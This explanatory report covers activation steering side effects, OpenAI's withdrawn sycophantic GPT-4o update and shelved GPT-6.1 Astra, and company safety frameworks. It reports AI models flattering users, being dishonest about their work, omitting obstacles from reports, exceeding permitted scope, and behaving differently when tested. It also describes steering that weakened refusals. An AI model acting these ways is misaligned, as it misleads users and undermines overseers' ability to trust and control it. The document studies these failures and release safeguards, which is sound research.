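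The bias tests found larger changes inside the sweet spot. Raising the same feature's strength from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active on text about age. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50% and anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%. The sweet spot limits how much knowledge a model loses, but the model's political answers can still change a great deal within it, and Anthropic set no limit on those changes.

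Turning up a feature for multiple perspectives reduced the overall bias score by about 3% and age bias by 17%, while accuracy on the bias test held steady. A neutrality feature also reduced bias but may have slightly lowered accuracy.

Prompts can have side effects too. Durmus and colleagues also tried changing the model's views with a prompt. When they told the model that it strongly supported abortion rights, it chose anti-immigration answers 41% of the time, compared with 16% when they told it that it generally supported them. A developer who rejects steering because of its side effects should also test the replacement prompt for side effects.

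### AxBench and the search for the best strength

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, using two Gemma 2 models. The task was to make the model include a given concept in its answer to an ordinary instruction. GPT-4o mini then scored the answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

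In one example, the instruction was to explain natural selection, and the steering concept was positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences. The model steered with an autoencoder feature began "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and went on as if reviewing a conference. The first two rows below use the published ratings. The third is an invented case in which the unsteered model answers the question.

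| Answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Plain average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| Steered | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Not steered | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |

Steering does much better than leaving the model alone on the harmonic mean, but no better on the plain average. Neither score reflects whether the explanation of natural selection is correct, because the judge is instructed to base the second rating only on whether the answer is on topic.

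For each concept and steering method, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on ten instructions. They chose the strength with the highest overall score on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five. This is a fair way to compare methods, since none loses because of a badly chosen strength. But it always selects a strength, even if all 14 work badly, so it can't show that any is good enough to use. Five instructions are also very few for choosing a setting.

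| Method | Average overall score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a steering method that learns its direction by training | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, added | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, clamped | 0.088 |

Here too, the team that designed the benchmark developed the best-scoring method of its kind, ReFT-r1, though they reported that it scored lower than prompting. The last two rows use the same features and differ mainly in how the researchers applied them, yet one score is nearly twice the other.

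Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark was unfair to autoencoders because many of its features had poor labels. They relabelled features by matching them to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the best matches, and tuned the strength of each on 20 instructions. On several subjects, their steered models then scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. They used clamping, the weaker option in the table, so the choice and labelling of features seem to have mattered more than the method of steering. Prompting also improved with the simpler labels and stayed ahead.

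Jørgensen and Hansen also found answers that clearly contained the concept but that the judge had given a zero for it. Even after improving the scores, they describe steering as "controlled" damage that makes a model less useful in production.

### Side effects within the permitted range

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, limited steering strength for each behaviour to the widest range in which every sampled output passed two checks. The text's perplexity under the unsteered model could rise by at most 20%, and its unique-content ratio, which falls when the model repeats itself, had to be at least 0.3.

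The strength limits varied greatly between models, even though the researchers had adjusted for the normal size of the activations. The limit was between 0.008 and 0.06 on Gemma-3-4B, depending on the behaviour, and between 0.3 and 0.8 on Qwen2.5-7B. A strength that is safe on Qwen2.5-7B could therefore ruin Gemma-3-4B's output.

Steering within these limits still caused side effects. Ong and colleagues steered about 50 behaviours on each of three models and had another language model score the outputs on 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. Most were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points, though a few exceeded a full point. One pattern, whether answers were longer and more elaborate or shorter, accounted for about 64% of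 the variation. About half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when the researchers removed that pattern, so the many developers who could accept a wordier model would still have other side effects to consider.

A developer can't rule out side effects by checking that two steering directions are dissimilar. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two directions is the same whichever comes first, so it can't predict these opposite effects. Ong and colleagues used the model's unsteered outputs to forecast side effects. Among the cases where the forecast effect was largest, the forecast was right about whether a behaviour would rise or fall 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common outcome. The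 forecast could help a tester decide what to check first, but it is wrong too often to replace testing.

An obvious check is whether a steered model still refuses harmful requests. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering models with directions learned from harmless data, for purposes such as producing a particular file format, made them refuse less and made attacks on their safeguards succeed more often. It recommends adding steering tests to safety audits before deployment.

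### Persona vectors

Persona vectors are directions for character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated process can find one from just a written description of the trait, again by taking a difference of averages. Researchers often limit the strength by checking that the text stays coherent. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), for instance, steers each trait at a fixed strength that preserves coherence.

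Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether coherence and MMLU are enough to detect damage. They studied a variant of steering in which developers add the vector while fine-tuning a model on data that would otherwise teach it the trait, then remove the vector afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, training pushes the weights less towards it. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded on HarmBench, a safety test, after fine-tuning on data that encourages hallucination (making things up).

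| Model | No steering during fine-tuning | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

As steering strength changed, coherence stayed level or rose slightly, and MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points. A developer checking only those two measures would have missed a change of up to 85 points in how often the model complied with harmful requests. In this case the change was an improvement, probably because steering offset damage from the fine-tuning data. With the sycophancy vector, the success rate on Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while results on a second safety test improved slightly. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences like these may be due to chance.

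How much general ability a model loses to steering depends heavily on the trait and on how developers apply the push. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports that steering a small Llama model to be concise or diplomatic left its MMLU accuracy within 5 to 10 points of the baseline, but that emotional and creative styles caused "catastrophic" losses. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports smaller losses in most cases from pushing only selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other words.

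*PERSONA* (2026) describes a method that sets the steering strength separately for each input, and reports that MMLU scores held steady or rose slightly. But the method chose strengths near zero on MMLU questions, so the result shows that it can avoid steering when steering isn't needed. It doesn't show how much active steering degrades performance.

A lower score for the unwanted trait doesn't always mean better behaviour. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a model challenged users in 16% of the cases where it should have, and steering it away from sycophancy raised that rate to only 20%. Steering with a direction built from examples of constructive disagreement raised it to 39%, but also raised unwarranted challenges from 1% to 5%. Someone running an advice service would have to decide whether the gain justified the extra unwarranted challenges.

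### What an average can hide

Steering can work on average and still push many individual answers the wrong way. For example, if it raises a score by three points on two questions and lowers it by three on a third, the average gain is one point. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often this happens in a Llama 2 model, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and attitudes.

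Steering directions built from each of seven kinds of prompt had a positive effect on average. But on about a third of the questions, steering made the wanted answer less likely relative to the alternative. The share ranged from 3% for some behaviours to 50% for others. A developer who saw only the average wouldn't know about any of these reversals. Fewer than a third of users would notice one, because a shift in probability doesn't always change the answer they see.

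Developers can partly predict how reliable steering will be before they try it. The steering direction is an average over many pairs of examples, and steering was more reliable when the individual pairs pointed the same way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that the direction for an easily steered behaviour tends to settle after fewer examples. An acceptance rule could also limit the share of inputs on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect. Braun and colleagues measure that share but don't propose a limit.

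The errors may also fall on particular groups of users. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction that separates a model's usual helpful manner from the way it behaves when playing other characters. To keep the model from drifting into character, the method sets a floor, τ, on how far its activations lie along this direction. If v has length one, the rule is

$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \tau - h \cdot v)\, v$$

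The rule raises activations below the floor up to it and leaves the rest unchanged. The researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of a large sample of the model's responses. They chose this level because it is roughly where the model's ordinary assistant answers lie, so the floor should leave a typical answer almost unchanged.

That reasoning holds only for English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, compared 31 languages in the model Qwen3-32B and found that the average default state was above the English floor only in English. In the other 30 languages, which played no part in setting the floor, the method would alter the model's ordinary state, most of all in languages with little text on the web, such as Swahili. Yoo and colleagues didn't test whether this makes the answers worse. It might even help, since models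 tend to comply with harmful requests more often in languages with little web text.

### Whether a reversible change deserves a looser limit

As of late 2026, it is unclear whether any major provider steers its main public model, rather than using steering only in research and testing. Some companies have promoted steering for use in products. Goodfire's *Feature steering for reliable and expressive AI engineering* tells developers that changing a feature is as easy as testing a new prompt. Anthropic was more cautious in its 2024 study, which concluded that steered models would need careful evaluation before deployment but did not say what results would be good enough.

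Steering could reasonably face a looser threshold than a change to the weights, because setting the steering strength to zero restores the original model exactly, whereas undoing a fact edit with a second edit may not. A provider could steer the model for a small group of users, monitor the results, and stop as soon as a problem appeared. Wrongly approving the change would then do less harm, provided that someone noticed the problem.

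It may be hard to notice when steering makes answers worse. Suppose one language accounts for 1% of a chatbot's conversations, and steering doubles the rate of bad answers in that language from 5% to 10%. The overall rate rises by only 0.05 points, which a provider could easily mistake for chance. Turning steering off also can't undo what users have already done on bad advice. A looser limit therefore makes sense only if the provider breaks its results down by language and type of request, and checks them often.

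The argument doesn't apply to the fine-tuning variant that Tang and colleagues tested. By the time a developer releases that model, the vector's effects are in the weights, and there is no longer a separate vector whose strength could be set to zero.

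## OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o and the release tests that followed

In April 2025 OpenAI approved an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI withdrew the update a few days later because the new version had become sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

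The update was broader than a surgical edit because OpenAI retrained the model with several aims at once. But the company had expected a "fairly subtle" change and didn't announce it in advance. It then published two accounts of what happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* briefly blames too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests, the doubts of some staff and the decision to launch anyway.

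### How the update made flattery pay

OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them into one model. The changes in the April update were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI suspects that together they caused the problem. Surgical edits carry the same risk if a developer approves them one at a time and never tests them together.

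The last stage of training is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In simplified form, with one main signal and one from users, an answer's total reward is

$$R = w_{\text{main}}\, r_{\text{main}} + w_{\text{user}}\, r_{\text{user}}$$

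Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. OpenAI believes something similar happened because its changes weakened the influence of the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before anyone tested the model, the choice of weights had partly determined how much damage was acceptable, as the choice of lambda does in fact editing and unlearning.

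### The tests it passed

OpenAI describes four kinds of check before a launch.

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model comes across in long use by experienced staff | Some testers said that it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
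| Trial with a small number of users (an A/B test) | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of OpenAI's pre-launch checks measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Nobody had asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy in particular, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

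The user trial was a poor substitute because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which the update had partly trained the model to earn. A good result was therefore likely whether the answers had improved or merely become more pleasing. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a fitting definition of sycophancy, in which a model tailors its answers "to exploit quirks in the human evaluators". A longer trial might have helped, since OpenAI admits it didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

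### Why the testers' doubts didn't stop the launch

OpenAI's decision-makers considered whether to hold back an update that had done well in evaluations and a user trial "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". They launched it because of the positive signals from users, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

Only the safety evaluations could formally block a launch. OpenAI gives no cutoff for the offline tests or the user trial, but a trial that compares a new model with the old one has an obvious dividing line, which is whether users prefer the new one. Nobody had set a similar line for the testers' concerns by deciding how many testers had to be uneasy, or how uneasy, to stop a launch. OpenAI therefore had to weigh their doubts against results that already looked like passes.

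OpenAI doesn't say how many testers objected to the update, or how often testers had doubts about updates that turned out well. If some testers feel that almost every new version is slightly off, a rule that lets any one of them block a launch would stop nearly every launch. OpenAI would have made better use of the testers' doubts by delaying the launch and building a test. Staff could have shown the model bad plans twice each, once as the user's own idea and once as a stranger's, and counted how often its verdict changed. They could then have run the same test on the previous version of GPT-4o for comparison.

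The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable. Although OpenAI had kept the old model and noticed the fault quickly, users still had some version of the faulty model over about five days.

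### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In the most important of its promised changes, OpenAI said it would formally treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It would do so based on rough measures or human judgement, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Until then, it had used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop releases.

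OpenAI also promised to

- add sycophancy tests to the launch process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- let volunteers try some models before launch;
- improve its offline tests and user trials;
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

Later documents show progress on several of these. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, has sections on hallucination and deception. (A system card is a company's report on a model's safety tests, published with the model.) For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI added tests for two deceptive habits that its researchers had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking, one of which was asking for unnecessary confirmations. OpenAI now also publishes separate documents for smaller changes, such as the October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna listed in its *Deployment safety*.

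By September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Alignment means how well a model keeps to what people want from it, so behaviour tests could now stop a model before OpenAI's staff used it. OpenAI was also no longer the only tester, as its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. But readers can't tell from a published test result what result would have stopped the release. Better evidence that behaviour problems can stop a launch came later that month.

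### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, *Wall Street Journal*, 28 September 2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two areas and wasn't reliable enough to release.

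One concern was deception, because the model wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done. The other was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quoted Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

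News outlets described the decision differently. Beaumont wrote that OpenAI was delaying the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company would not release it, and *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) called it cancelled. Zeff reported that OpenAI would concentrate on making future models safer.

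As in 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release a model that was more useful in some ways but behaved worse. This time it refused because of the behaviour, so it kept its promise to treat such problems as grounds for refusal, at least in this case. The decision doesn't show that the company now trusts hunches over metrics, because GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on alignment tests. The people who objected to it could cite those scores, while the testers of GPT-4o had none to cite.

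OpenAI does not appear to have published those scores or the level that would have passed. It evidently has cutoffs, because it reported strengthening its alignment "thresholds" after a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also published results from a related test of the previous model in *GPT-6 Astra*. The test gave models a difficult or impossible task and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in the released product, and GPT-6 Astra in none. If OpenAI used the same test on GPT-6.1 Astra, a single violation would have counted as a decline. The public can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed in 1% of cases or 40%.

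### When a new model is "about the same" as the old one

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) compares them with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model released to the public. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models performed "similarly" to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* adds that they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, and that extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

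The summary doesn't define how close two scores must be to count as similar. Without a margin, the verdict can depend on how many tasks the testers run, as it does in TOFU. Suppose the old model hides an obstacle in 5% of tasks and the new one in 7%. In a one-sided equivalence test with a margin of Δ, n tasks per model and failure rates p, the new model passes if

$$(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}) + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{new}}(1-p_{\text{new}}) + p_{\text{old}}(1-p_{\text{old}})}{n}} < \Delta$$

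The square root is the standard error of the difference, and the factor 1.645 gives a 95% upper limit on the rise. With a hypothetical margin of four percentage points, this test and an ordinary significance test give opposite results.

| Tasks per model | p-value of the ordinary test | Verdict | Upper limit on the rise | Verdict with a four-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.40 | No significant difference | 5.9 points | Fail |
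| 2,000 | 0.008 | Significantly worse | 3.2 points | Pass |

Someone still has to justify the four-point margin. A margin that is right for a forgotten file would probably be too wide for a concealed security breach.

GPT-6 Astra may also have been a poor baseline. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards in detail, says it "seemed pretty misaligned" to him. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so equal scores would mean that safety is declining. The findings he relays partly support this, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that behaves better when tested could match its predecessor's score and still do worse in ordinary use.

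Small declines could also add up from one release to the next, as they can over a series of edits, unless the company sets a fixed ceiling or tests every new model against the same early version. Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, rather than with the shelved model, at least avoided a lower baseline.

GPT-6.2 Astra's weaknesses also make the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra harder to interpret. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it wasn't always honest about its actions, then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles from its reports (listed in the card under "Blocker Deception"). There may be a good explanation, such as a much smaller decline in GPT-6.2 Astra or an effective remedy in Codex, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both models without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores.

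### Whether the company should keep its discretion

New models fail in ways nobody has listed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways the existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. A company that had promised to release any model that passed the listed tests would have had no grounds for pausing access.

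The GPT-4o case supports the same argument, even though OpenAI used its discretion badly. A strict rule based on the tests it had in April 2025 would also have approved the update. The only warning came from people whose impressions didn't correspond to any test. Publishing every test and cutoff might also encourage developers to train models to pass them, much as the thumbs-up signal rewarded GPT-4o for pleasing users.

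The argument against discretion is that nobody outside the company can check an unpublished standard. OpenAI builds most of the tests, sets the threshold and decides whether a model meets it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. A company in this position could lower its threshold when a rival releases a strong model and still say truthfully that its own model had met it.

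Outside pressure can also push towards caution. Beaumont noted that OpenAI announced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over safety. This timing is not evidence that the stated reasons were false. It would have mattered less if the scores had been published, because readers could have judged the decision by the results.

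OpenAI publishes figures for some of its other safeguards. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out protections for research, internal use and public release. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), one of these is a 35-second limit for stopping a model's output in research work after an instruction to stop. A time limit is easier to state than a tolerable amount of deception, which depends on the task and on how serious the lie is. But OpenAI had already scored GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on exceeding their permissions, so it can measure at least some behaviour well enough to publish a limit.

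OpenAI could publish minimum scores for the failures it already knows about and still hold back a model that meets them all, as it promised in 2025. It would only have to explain why if it released a model that missed one. Under such a rule, GPT-6.2 Astra's poorer reporting of obstacles would either have fallen within a stated margin or have required OpenAI to publish a reason for the exception.

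## AI companies' safety frameworks, safety cases and European law

OpenAI doesn't publish the scores at which deception would stop a release, but it does publish thresholds for the most severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons. These thresholds are part of its safety framework. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities or risks require which safeguards. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have such a framework. The rules in these frameworks mostly concern new and more capable models, so it isn't obvious how they would apply to a small change to an existing one.

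### How a safety framework works

A framework starts from capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new protections. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If staff couldn't show through testing that a model was safely below that level, the company treated it as having crossed the threshold and had to add stronger protections against misuse and theft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decided whether the evidence was good enough and whether to release the model.

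A company may therefore release a model that has crossed a capability threshold if it has added the required safeguards, and the acceptance decision depends on whether those safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's rule sensibly counted weak evidence against the model, whereas an edited model can pass TOFU's statistical test because the tester asked too few questions.

A developer could use a surgical edit at either step, unlearning an ability to bring a model below a threshold or presenting the edit as one of the safeguards. The 2025 policy made the first use difficult because it instructed testers to assume that attackers might steal the weights, to remove safety training that could hide an ability, and to fine-tune the model before measuring what it could do. Under those conditions, an edit such as RMU would have done little to keep a model below a threshold, because further training can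 undo it.

### Four frameworks compared

| Framework | What the thresholds describe | Numerical threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Tasks that a model could do or help with | For automated AI research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | "High" and "Critical" capabilities | For AI that improves itself | Company leaders, advised by an internal group |
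| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | "Critical" capability levels and, in some areas, "tracked" ones | None | Internal safety and compliance councils |
| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | Catastrophic outcomes | None | Senior managers |

For Google DeepMind and Meta, the last two columns are based on the 2025 versions of their frameworks. At all four companies, employees set the thresholds, and the company can rewrite them.

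### Anthropic's uncertain threshold

In a footnote about the weapons threshold in its 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" and that it kept a list of capabilities that would lead it to add protections. It planned to share the list with organisations such as government AI safety institutes but not with the public. It is reasonable to keep such a list secret, but outsiders could see only a threshold that depended on the word "significantly".

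Anthropic dropped the footnote from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) without settling the question. The company now writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It says a developer should instead make "a strong argument" that its models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. It concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ideally judge whether the arguments are adequate. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judge them. If a major reason for going ahead is that other companies' models already pose similar risks, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, must also approve.

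Its one numerical threshold, for AI that automates AI research, illustrates how hard it is to fix a number. The 2025 version counted a year of progress as dramatic if it matched two years at the average rate for 2018 to 2024. Anthropic estimated that rate by multiplying the yearly growth in computing power, the gain from better algorithms and the gain from improvements after initial training:

$$4.2 \times 2.8 \times 3 \approx 35, \qquad 35^2 \approx 1{,}200$$

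It rounded the result to 1,000, so a model would cross the threshold if it contributed to a thousandfold rise in effective computing power within a year. The factor of 3 was an informal estimate. A factor of 2 would have put the threshold at about 550, and a factor of 4 at about 2,200.

The 2026 version keeps the idea of doubled progress but drops the fixed figure. It compares progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest rate the company has seen over at least three generations of models. A model also crosses the threshold if it could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at a cost within a factor of five. Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

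Crossing a threshold also commits Anthropic to less than it used to. The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't promise to follow the industry standard alone. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise its commitments, and the 2025 policy even said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival went ahead without them. But a company that has to rewrite a public rule before departing from it faces questions it could avoid under a looser rule.

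Anthropic can also be stricter than its commitments require. Its policy states that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases those commitments don't cover. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up.

### What prompts a new assessment

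Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to repeat its full assessment if a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold since the last one, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order one at any time. A surgical edit adds almost nothing to effective computing power, so an edited model could go up to six months without a full assessment unless the officer ordered one.

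Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those already analysed. An edit that made a model refuse fewer dangerous requests would not make it more capable. Anthropic promises to keep its protections as described in its risk reports or to report noteworthy changes, but it would usually report a change after making it.

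OpenAI's framework covers updates that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards don't address, including small updates with unexpectedly large capability gains. The rule works only if someone routinely tests small updates too, since staff can't discover an unexpected gain without testing. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version called for a further assessment when a later version of a model had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better.

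All these rules test for gains in ability, but most damage from surgical edits is lost knowledge or changed behaviour. The sycophancy that made OpenAI withdraw its GPT-4o update wouldn't have triggered any of them.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold and the Astra model

OpenAI was the first of the four companies to test its highest threshold on a real product. On 7 August 2026, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on its own tests and the judgement of experts, it "cannot rule out" that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold because, with the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra later that month with stronger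 safeguards.

Because of the threshold, OpenAI paused work on Astra, stopped about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It also required new monitoring for its most capable training runs. The monitoring checks every token, is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to computing costs.

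But the same article reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI announced this revision while it was deciding what the framework required for Astra. There may have been good reasons, since such a model was hard to foresee in 2023. An outside regulator would have faced the same problem, but would not have been waiting to release the product. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version yet.

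### Google DeepMind, Meta and the case of xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the levels at which a model may pose severe risks without extra safeguards. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels in some areas. It had earlier said that its assessments end in "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025). The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the new governance section as thin and the framework as still dependent on internal judgement.

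Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. Meta's 2025 version allowed release if a model gave no significant help towards a threat scenario, ruled out release if the help was significant, and called for development to stop if the model could uniquely enable the whole scenario. Starting from outcomes has an advantage for surgical edits, because an edit can make a bad outcome more likely without making the model more capable, but it helps only if someone tests the model again after the edit.

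The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the 2025 frameworks and found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained how it defined its thresholds. Google DeepMind referred to "ongoing analysis" without giving details.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did publish numbers that year. Its model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Numbers like these suit surgical edits well, because a developer can rerun the tests cheaply after every change. But the institute found that xAI had not tied either number to a particular threat or safeguard, and a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

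### The parts of a safety case

Several of these companies are moving from fixed tests towards safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has four parts: the scope, the main claim, the argument that breaks this claim into smaller ones, and the evidence for each smaller claim.

Suppose a company wants to offer an edited model through its own service and relies on unlearning to keep it from helping with biological weapons. The main claim might be that the release raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by no more than some small amount. Three smaller claims could support it:

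- The edited model can't give useful help.
- Customers can't restore the knowledge through prompts or the company's fine-tuning service.
- Staff would notice repeated attempts in time to stop them.

The evidence might include WMDP scores, retraining experiments and trials of the monitoring system.

The acceptance criterion is the "small amount" in the main claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide what risk is unacceptable. Other cutoffs appear lower in the argument, such as the company's decision that a WMDP score of 28% counts as no useful help. A safety case can't determine what these cutoffs should be, but it makes them easier to find and challenge.

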